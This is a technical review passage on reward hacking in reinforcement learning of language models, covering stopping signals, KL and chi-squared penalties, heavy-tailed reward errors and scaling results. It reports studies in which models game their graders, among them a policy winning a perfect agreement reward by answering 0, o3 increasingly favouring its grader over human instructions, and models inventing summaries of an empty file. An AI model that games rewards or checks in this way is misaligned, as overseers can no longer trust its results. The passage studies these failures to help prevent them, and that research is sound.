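Frequent checks by strong judges are expensive, so Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested a signal that needs no judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. In each field, they trained it once with a weak verifier and once with a strong one. The verifier is the model that checks answers against the rubric to compute the reward. As a reference standard, a panel of three leading models from different companies graded the same answers by the same rubrics.

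Their signal is the "self-internalization gap". The policy writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in its prompt. The gap is the average log-probability per token that the policy gives these answers without the rubric, minus the average with it. If the average is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.7 with it, the gap is −0.2. A gap near zero means that the policy writes much the same way without the rubric as with it.

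In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of their peak. The training verifier's own score peaked at or near the final checkpoint in each run, so watching it would not have led anyone to stop early. With the weak verifiers, the gap peaked partway through training and then levelled off or fell. The results on a separate medical benchmark were consistent with this. The policy trained with the weak verifier did best there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

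This is good evidence that a signal that takes little compute can detect when a weak verifier has stopped being useful. However, it comes from only four main runs, and a margin of 100 steps is wide when the benchmark peaks at step 200.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose a different signal, based on their reward model InfoRM. They measure the share of the policy's answers whose internal representations in InfoRM are statistical outliers compared with those of the starting model's answers. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking tended to be outliers, while normal answers from the trained policies did not. A team could therefore stop training when the share of outliers rises. However, an exploit that was already common in the starting model's answers would not show up as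 an outlier, and GPT-4's labels are themselves a proxy for reward hacking.

*EvalStop* (2026) tests automatic stopping for a platform that runs many training jobs at once. The system monitors downstream evaluation scores and stops runs that appear to be overoptimizing. It achieved 98% precision and stopped 1.5% of healthy runs. Two simpler rules, stopping at a fixed point in the run and stopping when the loss levels off, either stopped far too many healthy runs or caught only about half as many bad ones. All the runs were simulated, so the figures are weak evidence of how clear the signal would be in real training.

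### When both judges share an error

The strong-verifier runs in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues show how a second proxy can fail. The self-internalization gap kept closing until the final checkpoint, and the medical benchmark kept improving, so neither gave a reason to stop. Judges that used the rubrics preferred the trained policy to the starting model, but strong judges that compared the answers without a rubric preferred the starting model. Training had made the answers more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant, and the rubrics did not cover those last three qualities well.

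The rubric-free judges are also language models, so their preference for the starting model doesn't prove that it was better. Their preference does show that changing the judge is not enough if the new judge applies the same criteria. The self-internalization gap is also limited by the rubric's criteria, because it measures how closely the policy's ordinary answers match the ones it writes with the rubric in its prompt.

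A more accurate judge may also make the same kinds of mistake, but less often. The weak verifier wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong one, but each kind of mistake made up almost the same share of both verifiers' errors. For example, both often accepted an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

A signal from the policy's own answers can fail completely. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model rewarded when its answer matched the majority of its samples for the same question. In examples from step 846, it answered 0 to unrelated science problems, even where its written reasoning had reached the correct result. All the samples agreed, so the reward was perfect, and a team using agreement as a sign of reliability would have seen no problem.

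Correct answers to even a few questions make a much better check. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was trained on an evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions. Late in training, its accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Stopping when accuracy on held-out problems began to fall would have avoided the collapse but, according to the paper, would have left the evaluator as easy to exploit as before. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of prompts prevented the collapse without early stopping. A team with few trustworthy answers may therefore do better to use some of them in the reward than to save them all for deciding when to stop.

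## Whether a KL penalty keeps the proxy trustworthy

A KL penalty discourages a policy from moving far from a reference policy, usually the starting model, without ending training early. Developers subtract from the reward an amount that grows as the policy moves away. The reward model was trained on outputs much like the reference policy's, so its scores should be most accurate for similar outputs. The penalty became standard in training on human comparisons, although some recent runs omit it.

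### The policy that the penalty favours

With the penalty, training aims to maximize

E[U] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the reference policy and β is the price of one nat of divergence, in points of reward. (This β has nothing to do with the β in the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted.) The best policy has a simple formula:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(U(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for U and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

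β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*.

At the optimum, each output's probability is its original probability times exp(U/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. A one-point lead in U multiplies an output's odds against another output by 2.7 when β is 1, but only by 1.2 when β is 5.

Suppose one output in a million from the reference policy is a hack, and the reward model scores it 20 points above everything else.

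| β | exp(20/β) | Share of hacks at the optimum | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 22,000 | 0.022 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 620,000 | 0.38 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 490 million | 0.998 | 13.8 |

The hack is negligible at β = 5, makes up half of all outputs at β = 20/log(1,000,000), or 1.45, and makes up almost all of them at β = 1. Developers who don't know about the hack cannot tell whether their β is above or below the halfway value. Making the hack much rarer lowers that value by much less, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the starting probability. If the hack were a thousand times rarer, it would still make up about half of all outputs at β = 0.97.

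A strong penalty also limits real improvements. Suppose 10% of the reference policy's summaries are clearer than the rest and score 2 points higher. Without the hack, their share at the optimum would be 45% at β = 1 but only 14% at β = 5.

These figures describe the optimum, which a training run may not reach. But a run that draws ten million samples should produce a one-in-a-million hack about ten times even if the hack's probability never rises, so training can easily find it.

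### A sweep of penalty strengths

Gao and colleagues trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several KL penalty strengths. At a given KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score was about the same whatever the strength of the penalty, and also without one.

A stronger penalty did make the policy's divergence level off instead of growing throughout the run, and the gold score levelled off too. Gao and colleagues therefore compare the penalty's effect on the gold score to early stopping. On the illustrative reinforcement learning curve given earlier, a penalty that held the policy at 25 nats would give a gain of 0.83, close to the peak, and so would stopping an unpenalized run at 25 nats.

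The KL penalty is more convenient than early stopping because nobody has to stop the run at the right moment. But choosing β well takes the same knowledge of the true goal as choosing when to stop.

At a given divergence, the penalized runs also had higher proxy scores but not higher gold scores. A team that watched only the proxy would have thought the penalty was improving its policy. Because of this wider gap, Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

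Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. PPO's limit on each update also complicates the result. It too slowed the policy's drift from its starting point, and it seemed to lead to less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, though they do not know why.

A KL penalty can still greatly affect where a run ends. In Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics experiments with a weak judge, the KL penalty prevented the larger model's collapse, though their gradient penalty did better. An unpenalized run stopped early might also have avoided the collapse, so this result doesn't contradict the sweep.

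### Heavy-tailed errors

The hack in the first example gained 20 points. If a reward model can make much larger errors, a policy may be able to exploit them with almost no increase in KL divergence. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out when this is possible.

The answer depends on the tail of the error X among the reference policy's outputs. The tail is heavy if

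e^(sx) P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every s > 0

When errors have a heavy tail, the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. A light tail falls at least as fast as some exponential, as in normal and exponential distributions. Under a power law with P(X > x) = 1/x³, one error in a million is larger than 100. Under an exponential law with P(X > x) = e^(−x), the chance of an error that large is about 4 in 10^44.

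Kwa and colleagues construct a policy that exploits a heavy tail. Let the average error start at zero, and pick a target c and a threshold t larger than c. Raise the probability of every output whose error is above t, all by the same factor, until such outputs have a total probability of c/t. Lower the probability of all other outputs to compensate. A fraction c/t of outputs now has errors of at least t, so the average error is roughly c or more. For large t, the KL divergence is approximately

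(c/t) log[ (c/t) / P(X > t) ]

which is less than (c/t) × (−log P(X > t)). With a heavy tail, −log P(X > t) eventually grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so dividing it by t gives a quantity that shrinks to zero. The KL divergence therefore vanishes as t increases, while the average error stays at c or above.

The table shows this for c = 10.

| Threshold t | Probability of a larger error at the start (power law) | Probability afterwards | KL divergence, power law | KL divergence, exponential law |
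|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 10^−12 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−18 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the power law, the average error rises by about 15 in every row. In the last row, a penalty with β = 1 subtracts 0.0003 points for that gain. With the exponential law, the average rises by about 10 and the divergence stays near 10 nats. It is possible to get the same rise from exponential errors with less divergence, but it still takes 7.6 nats.

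This difference holds for light tails in general. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a quantity has a light tail under the reference policy, limiting a new policy's KL divergence from the reference also limits the quantity's average under the new policy, and that average returns to its original value as the divergence goes to zero. If the true goal V has a light tail and the reward has a heavy one, some policies can therefore get arbitrarily high reward while V barely changes, which they call "catastrophic Goodhart".

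The result for reward distributions also applies to language models. A model writes one token at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so we can reweight whole texts by their reward and calculate the next-token probabilities that would produce the new distribution. A summarizer built like the last row would write exactly as before in 99,999 cases out of 100,000 and produce a text with an enormous score in the remaining case.

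### Light tails and independence

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the average of V under the KL-penalized optimum grows without limit as β shrinks to zero, provided that V and X are light-tailed and independent, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution. Weakening the penalty does no lasting harm in this case, because further optimization eventually produces as much true value as one wants.

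Independence matters because the optimum weights each output by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). If X is independent of V, the second factor has the same average at every value of V, so V ends up with the same distribution as if the reward had no error. When V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, its average at the optimum is 1/β. The calculation requires the average of exp(X/β) to be finite, which is true for normal errors at any β but for exponential errors only when β is large enough. β can therefore go to zero only if the errors have tails thinner than exponential.

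Kwa and colleagues give an example where the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but are not independent of quality. V is again normal with variance 1. The error is zero when V is below −1 or above 1, and has a standard deviation of 2 when V is in between, so only outputs of middling quality can score higher than they should.

| β | Average V with independent normal errors | Average V with errors only on middling outputs |
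|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.49 |

Halving β doubles the average true value in the independent case but hardly changes it in the other case. Even with a very small β, the average in the last column would only approach 1, because the optimum would be almost entirely middling outputs whose errors happen to raise their proxy scores.

Kwa and colleagues accept that real reward models seem to violate independence. They think this explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appear to have light tails. A policy that pursues high errors may pick up features that people actively dislike. Kwa and colleagues also do not rule out that Gao and colleagues' reward models had heavy-tailed errors.

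### Whether training would find such a policy

The heavy-tailed theorem proves that there are policies with a high reward, a tiny KL divergence and no gain in true value, but not that training finds them. These policies are one family among many that score highly, and Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case true value might grow as well.

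Turner and Pope's point about sampling also applies here. In the table for c = 10, the policies with the lowest divergence rely on the rarest outputs, so these exploits are the hardest for a policy to discover from its own samples. A run with ten million samples should include about ten errors above 100. Its chance of including even one above 10,000 is about 1 in 100,000, unless intermediate outputs lead the policy there step by step.

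Kwa and colleagues are more worried about two set-ups. In one, developers apply a function with an upper limit to the average reward. Once the function's output is close to its limit, the policy can improve further only by lowering its divergence, so every near-optimal policy has almost the same true value as the reference policy. In the other, developers adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target. A policy at the target can still raise its reward by making its exploits more extreme, but to stay within the target it must then exploit less often or give up some quality. Kwa and colleagues expect it to give up quality, since exploiting less often would reduce its reward more. Their argument about this second set-up is informal.

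A bound works much better when it limits the reward for each output. If the developers in the first example cap the hack's advantage at 3 points, its share at β = 1 drops from 0.998 to 0.00002. But a cap can do harm when very large values are real. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent, which would ignore huge gains and losses if they changed its reward no more than moderate ones.

### The tails of two reward models

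To find out whether heavy tails occur in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat.

The Pythia model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for the chat model's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous because one outlier might indicate a heavy tail. The chat model's texts are the more relevant test, since nobody would use a random token generator as a reference policy.

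Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and its average reward would rise by only 0.019 or 0.026 points, depending on whether the chat model's average score was 0.33 or −0.33 (the paper's formula and its printed result disagree about the sign). With the same KL divergence, a policy could instead keep only the highest-scoring output in about every 630,000.

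This is decent evidence against the catastrophic case for these two models. However, the tests measured the tail of the reward, which is only an indirect sign of the tail of the error, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. A light tail also doesn't rule out the hack in the first example. A sample of 16,000 texts would have less than a 2% chance of including a one-in-a-million hack, but a hack worth 20 points would still dominate the model's output when the penalty is weak.

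### KL control built into the loss

Some training methods use the formula for the KL-penalized optimum to do without a separate reward model. Solving it for the reward gives U(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. The Z term cancels when one subtracts one summary's score from another's, so the policy's own probabilities can take the place of scores in the comparison loss. The best-known method of this kind, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes

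−log σ( β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)] )

for each comparison in which the labeler preferred A to B. As before, a larger β should keep the policy closer to the reference.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summarization task. They trained Pythia models of three sizes, from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, at seven values of β. They then used GPT-4 to measure how often the models' summaries beat the human-written ones.

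As the KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell. With small values of β, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after about a quarter of the training data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. The smallest model started to decline almost immediately. The largest model trained with IPO was an exception and declined little or not at all. IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected summaries, while DPO's keeps falling as the margin grows.

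Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted about as well. Length did not fully explain the decline, since it also occurred in models trained with a correction for length.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to outputs that appear in no comparison. Suppose labelers compared only summaries A and B and were evenly split, and the reference policy writes each of them 49.5% of the time and a third summary, C, 1% of the time. The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of its probabilities for A and B, so it is the same for a policy that writes A and B half the time each as for one that writes C 99% of the time and A and B 0.5% each. The second policy has a KL divergence of 4.5 nats from the reference. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods moved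 a substantial share of probability to sequences outside the data, while both compared sequences became less likely.

These results are weaker evidence about PPO with a KL penalty, because that penalty measures divergence on the policy's own samples and would therefore penalize the shift to C. They show that a loss derived from the KL-penalized objective does not by itself keep a policy close to its reference. The size of the decline is uncertain because GPT-4's verdicts are only a proxy for summary quality.

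### A chi-squared penalty

*Correlated Proxies* proposes a different penalty, based on the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y)²/Q(y) − 1

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio P/Q over the new policy's outputs, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. So when the new policy makes a very rare output more common, chi-squared rises much more than KL.

| Change in one output's probability | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
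|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 1% to 90% | 3.8 | 80 |
| One in a million to 2% | 0.18 | 400 |
| One in a million to 90% | 12.1 | 810,000 |

By KL divergence, the third change is smaller than the first. By chi-squared, it is about 600 times larger.

The argument for chi-squared rests on a bound. Suppose the proxy and the true goal have a correlation of r across what the reference policy does. Let ΔU and ΔV be the changes in average proxy reward and average true reward relative to the reference policy, each in units of its standard deviation under that policy. If the new policy never does anything the reference policy never does, then

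ΔV ≥ (1/r) [ ΔU − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

With r = 0.9, a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation at a chi-squared divergence of 2 must also raise true reward by at least 0.43 standard deviations. At a divergence of 10, the lower bound is −0.42, so true reward may fall. The proposed objective therefore subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward.

The construction for heavy-tailed errors also fails under this penalty if the errors have finite variance. In the table's three rows for c = 10, the KL divergence under the power law shrinks from 1.06 to 0.0003, while √χ² grows from about 100 to about 10,000.

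The usual penalty compares the two policies' actions in each state. The second change that *Correlated Proxies* proposes is to compare their occupancy measures, which are the visit counts described earlier, expressed as shares of the total. In one of its tests, a policy gives insulin to simulated patients with diabetes, and the proxy puts weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changes the actions, but over time it takes the patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

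The table shows the true reward (higher is better) in five environments, with each penalty set to its best strength. The occupancy columns compare states and actions together.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
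| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chat model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Training without a penalty did worse than the reference policy in every environment, and any of these penalties was much better than none. For glucose control, nearly all of the further improvement came from penalizing differences in occupancy instead of differences in actions. Using chi-squared instead of KL mattered most for the tomato robot, which could score well on the proxy by standing in a sprinkler that made every plant look watered.

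For the chat model, the two ways of measuring divergence are equivalent because each episode is a single reply. Chi-squared beat KL by 0.13 points in this setting, but the KL runs varied by 0.27 points between random seeds. Whatever the merits of the bound, this result is weak evidence for replacing the KL penalty in a summarizer. The gap between the two penalties might be larger for models that act over many steps.

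### Problems with the repair

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found two weaknesses in the method. First, nobody can calculate occupancy exactly in these environments, so the method trains a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimates the ratio from its output. That network received too few updates, so the trained policy still visited some states that the reference policy never reached, which the penalty should prevent. Training the network more thoroughly made these visits much rarer.

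The second weakness is that the original experiments used the true reward to set the strength of the penalty. A team that could do this would have little need for a proxy, so the results in the table are closer to the best each penalty can do than to what a team should expect.

Liu and colleagues propose training against the worst true reward that is consistent with the assumed correlation. If the proxy reward has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, the quantity to maximize is

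r E[U] − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − E[U]²)

The second term now penalizes only the divergence that the rise in proxy reward doesn't account for. Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case rewards than the original method's and were competitive on true reward. But they trained for worst-case reward, so the improvement there is not very surprising. The method still needs a value for r. They picked values between 0.3 and 0.9 by comparing worst-case returns, and they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the best one.

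### Which variants a KL penalty can address

A KL penalty is best suited to extremal Goodhart. The unusual outputs behind this failure have low probability under the reference policy, so making them common incurs a large KL penalty. In the first example, the penalty works well until an error is large enough relative to β, and then it fails suddenly.

A KL penalty does not correct regressional Goodhart. If the true value V and the proxy's error X are normal and independent, their averages at the optimum rise by Var(V)/β and Var(X)/β. A stronger penalty reduces both increases in the same proportion, so the share of the reward gain that is true improvement stays the same.

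The penalty can fail to prevent causal failures because they often involve ordinary behaviour. Suppose 30% of the reference policy's summaries contain padding, which adds 1 point to the score. At β = 2, the rare 20-point hack stays at about 2%, but padding rises from 30% to 41%. A useful habit with the same starting share and the same effect on the score would also rise to 41%, because the formula depends only on U and π₀.

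Adversarial Goodhart in the strict sense is even harder to prevent with a KL penalty. A policy with its own goal might act on that goal only rarely. Raising the probability of an output from one in a billion to one in 10,000 adds about 0.001 nats to the KL divergence, which is far too little for any ordinary penalty to discourage. And if the reference policy already had the goal, the penalty would work against removing it in training.

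## Whether any of these limits holds as training scales

A KL penalty or stopping rule that works in one training run may fail in the next if developers use a larger policy, a larger or more accurate grader, more reinforcement learning, or longer tasks. Researchers have varied the size of policies and graders in controlled experiments. There is much less controlled evidence about very long runs and tasks, where most public information comes from tests of finished models.

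### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although the larger policy might be expected to find the reward model's errors sooner. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less. Results were similar whether the reward model had 12 million parameters or 3 billion. Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger policy may be a more accurate model of the human demonstrations it learned from, which would not make it optimize harder against the reward model. They also note that a trend could be hard to see with only two policy sizes.

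Earlier the same year, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) reported a more worrying pattern in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents in four simulated environments with nine flawed proxy rewards, and varied the agents' network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As the networks grew, true reward fell with five of the nine proxies, and with four of those five it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

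One of these proxies rewarded the average speed of cars on a highway, although the true goal included short commutes. Small networks learned to merge a car from the on-ramp, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp, which raised the average speed because the highway traffic never had to make room, but left that car stuck. A team that chose its safeguards by studying the small networks would have had no warning of this.

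Larger networks did not always do worse in Pan and colleagues' experiments. In an aeroplane game, the proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true goal was to score points. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored more points. The agents were trained from scratch, so these results may not carry over to language models, which start from a pretrained model.

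Mahmoud and colleagues recently repeated their medical experiment with a weak verifier, using language-model policies of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters as well as 7 billion. The larger policies earned higher scores from the reference panel, but the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' result. The self-internalization gap also remained a good stopping signal. Choosing a checkpoint by this gap lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score at any size, while choosing by the training verifier's score lost between 0.45% and 1.81%.

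A partial challenge comes from Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained Qwen3 policies to write stories, using judge models that compared pairs of stories, and measured quality with a separate 32-billion-parameter "gold" judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, the time of the peak depended strongly on policy size:

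| Policy size | When the gold rating peaked, in a run of about 460 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Near the end |
| 4B | Around step 320 |
| 8B | Around step 130 |

The 8-billion-parameter policy still reached the highest peak of the four, so its size helped as long as someone stopped the run in time. A step limit chosen on the smallest policy would have stopped the largest far too late. These results don't directly contradict Gao and colleagues, who located their peaks by KL divergence rather than by steps. The larger policy may have moved further per step, but Raychev and colleagues' records of KL divergence are too rough to check this. The early peak also depended on the judge. With a judge of the same size that gave only a verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy was still near its best at step 450.

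Other work finds that larger models exploit their rewards less. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that reward hacking became less common as models grew, but even the 32-billion-parameter model had a hacking rate of 11.9% with the better of two reward designs. With the worse design, the reward still favoured the wrong behaviour on average at that size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which collects results on scale, also lists Rafailov and colleagues' finding that their 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less than their 1-billion-parameter one.

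These results can all be right. A larger model is usually better both at doing the task and at exploiting the grader, so policy size alone doesn't determine whether the final share of exploits rises or falls. In the earlier pass-or-fail example, a model that began with 20% honest solutions and 1% exploits ended with about 5% exploits. If a larger model begins with 40% honest solutions and 4% exploits, the final share rises to 9%. If it begins with the same 40% but only 1.5% exploits, the final share falls to under 4%.

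### Larger and more accurate graders

The evidence on grader size is more consistent. Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, each fitted to 90,000 comparisons. Larger reward models led to higher peak gold scores. In the curve for reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the reward model's size, while β fell by roughly the same amount each time that size doubled.

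A small change in β has a large effect on the peak gain, which is β exp(α/β − 1). With the illustrative values used earlier, α = 0.36 and β = 0.12, the peak gain is 0.89 at a divergence of 55 nats. If a larger reward model lowers β to 0.10, the peak gain rises to 1.35 and occurs at 181 nats. The team could therefore train for longer with the larger reward model and get a better result.

However, larger reward models could not make up for too little data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, but collecting four times as many helped substantially.

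Raychev and colleagues found that increasing the judge's size helped even when the judge was already larger than the policy. They rated policies on an Elo scale, which converts wins in pairwise comparisons into points. With verdict-only judges, a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at 1,488 points when the judge was its own size, 1,549 when the judge had 8 billion parameters, and 1,719 when it had 14 billion. On the usual Elo scale, the highest-scoring of these policies would win about 79% of comparisons with the lowest-scoring. Among reasoning judges, however, the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

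Training against a more accurate grader did not always produce a better policy. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but training against the verdict-only judges produced policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. In another test, training against a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than training against a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy. A team that switches to a grader because it scores higher on a benchmark could therefore make its policy worse.

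The gold judge is also a proxy, and there are reasons to doubt it here. It was a verdict-only Qwen3 model, so it may have shared preferences with the verdict-only judges. Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, and it preferred those from policies trained with verdict-only judges in 42 of them, close to an even split. In one of the settings where a verdict-only judge came out ahead, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak had the same opening line. A human reader would probably notice this quickly, but the gold judge still rated the policy highly.

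### More reinforcement learning

Longer training produces more samples that the reward model overrates and more updates that reinforce them. Gao and colleagues' fitted curve for reinforcement learning gives a rough idea of how narrow the safe range might be. The gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance d at which it peaks, and without a KL penalty d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A run that peaks at step 1,000 would therefore lose its whole gain by about step 2,700, and training ten times as long against the same reward model would leave it well below its starting point.

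This extrapolation relies on a curve fitted to one set of experiments, and a rule that reliably checks answers may not cause any decline. But Pan and colleagues found the same general shape in a very different setting, a version of the aeroplane game where the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. True reward rose with the proxy at first, then fell as training continued.

In publicly available models, reinforcement learning seems to make exploitation more common. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of open-weight models. In each pair, the second model was the first after reasoning training that included reinforcement learning. They tested the models in eight settings where an unintended action would score well. In one, the model had to summarize several articles, one of which was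 an empty file, and the check only looked at the answer's format. A model that invented a summary for the empty file counted as having exploited the check.

The trained model exploited its task more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because many of the models' training environments involved coding. Part of the increase probably reflects greater ability rather than a greater tendency to cheat, because some of the untrained models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. The comparison has only two points for each pair, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues leave open whether the rate rises steadily during training or jumps at some stage.

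*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research that followed the model o3 during training. The researchers gave o3 information about what users, developers and the grading algorithm each preferred, then tested it where the grader's preferences conflicted with human instructions. The model strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training progressed. This is close to a test that would distinguish a model that aims to satisfy its grader from one that has only learned habits the grader rewards. The result also gives reason for caution about early stopping, since a checkpoint that looks acceptable may already be partway along such a trend.

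### Training without a KL penalty

As training runs have grown longer, some developers have removed the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo left it out for tasks with rule-based rewards. Their paper explains that the penalty slows training and may not improve performance, citing Gao and colleagues' tests of different penalty strengths for the second point.

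There is a good argument for training without a KL penalty when a rule checks the right thing. Unlike a reward model, a rule that compares a final answer with the correct one has not learned from any outputs, so it should be as accurate at a KL divergence of 500 nats as at 5. A penalty would then only limit the policy's improvement. In Ackermann and colleagues' tests with a rule-based reward, the smaller model solved more problems without a KL penalty than with one.

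The argument is much weaker for unit tests, which a program can pass without solving the problem, and it does not apply to learned judges. Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping the penalty risks reward hacking with reward models and judge models. For example, their larger model collapsed when trained on a judge's scores. Developers who mix rule-based and learned rewards in one run cannot rely on an argument that covers only rule-based rewards.

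Some recipes keep a KL penalty that is too weak to matter much. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with a KL coefficient of 0.00003. If that is read as the points of reward subtracted per nat, making a one-in-a-billion behaviour certain would lower the reward by 0.0006 points, while a correct verdict earned at least 1. Readers therefore learn little from a report that a team used a KL penalty unless it gives the coefficient.

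Their policy training also favoured weak regularization. Of the five values of the DPO coefficient β they tried, 0.002 gave the weakest regularization, and the policy's gold rating peaked at 1,122 points there, compared with 357 at β = 0.1. But these runs lasted only about 260 steps, and the recorded KL divergence was below 1 nat at both peaks. The result suggests that strong regularization can hold back useful learning early in a run, but it provides little evidence about what weak regularization would do in a run many times as long.

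### Longer tasks

The summarizer writes at most 48 tokens, but a coding agent may write tens of thousands as it reads files, runs commands and edits programs. The KL divergence for a whole text is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so a given total allows less divergence per token, on average, in a longer text.

Suppose the reference policy takes some action in 1% of its attempts at a task. Making the action certain, and changing nothing else, produces a KL divergence from the reference policy of log(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats. Over 10,000 tokens, an average of 0.001 nats per token, which a team might consider very small, allows 10 nats, more than twice that amount.

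| Length of output | Total allowed at 0.001 nats per token | Rarest behaviour that this could make certain |
|---|---|---|
| 48 tokens | 0.048 nats | One already present 95% of the time |
| 1,000 tokens | 1 nat | One present 37% of the time |
| 10,000 tokens | 10 nats | One in 22,000 |
| 100,000 tokens | 100 nats | One in 10^43 |

A limit of 0.001 nats per token would prevent almost any change to the summarizer, but it would barely constrain an agent that writes 100,000 tokens if the change is concentrated in a few decisions. The decision to overwrite a test file, for example, may take only a handful of tokens.

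A team can avoid this by penalizing the total divergence instead of the average, but that can favor exploits over useful improvement, which may consist of many small changes on a long task. Suppose that working more carefully throughout a 10,000-token task adds 0.001 nats of divergence per token, or 10 nats in total, while an exploit needs a single action that the reference policy takes 1% of the time, which adds about 4.6 nats. If both earn 1 point and the penalty is 0.05 points per nat, the careful policy keeps 0.50 points and the exploiting policy keeps 0.77.

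Longer tasks also weaken the protection that comes from training a model only on its own samples. If each action has a one-in-10,000 chance of uncovering an exploit, an attempt with 10 actions uncovers one about 0.1% of the time. With 1,000 actions, that rises to about 9.5%, which is often enough for training to reinforce the exploit.

### Tests of frontier models

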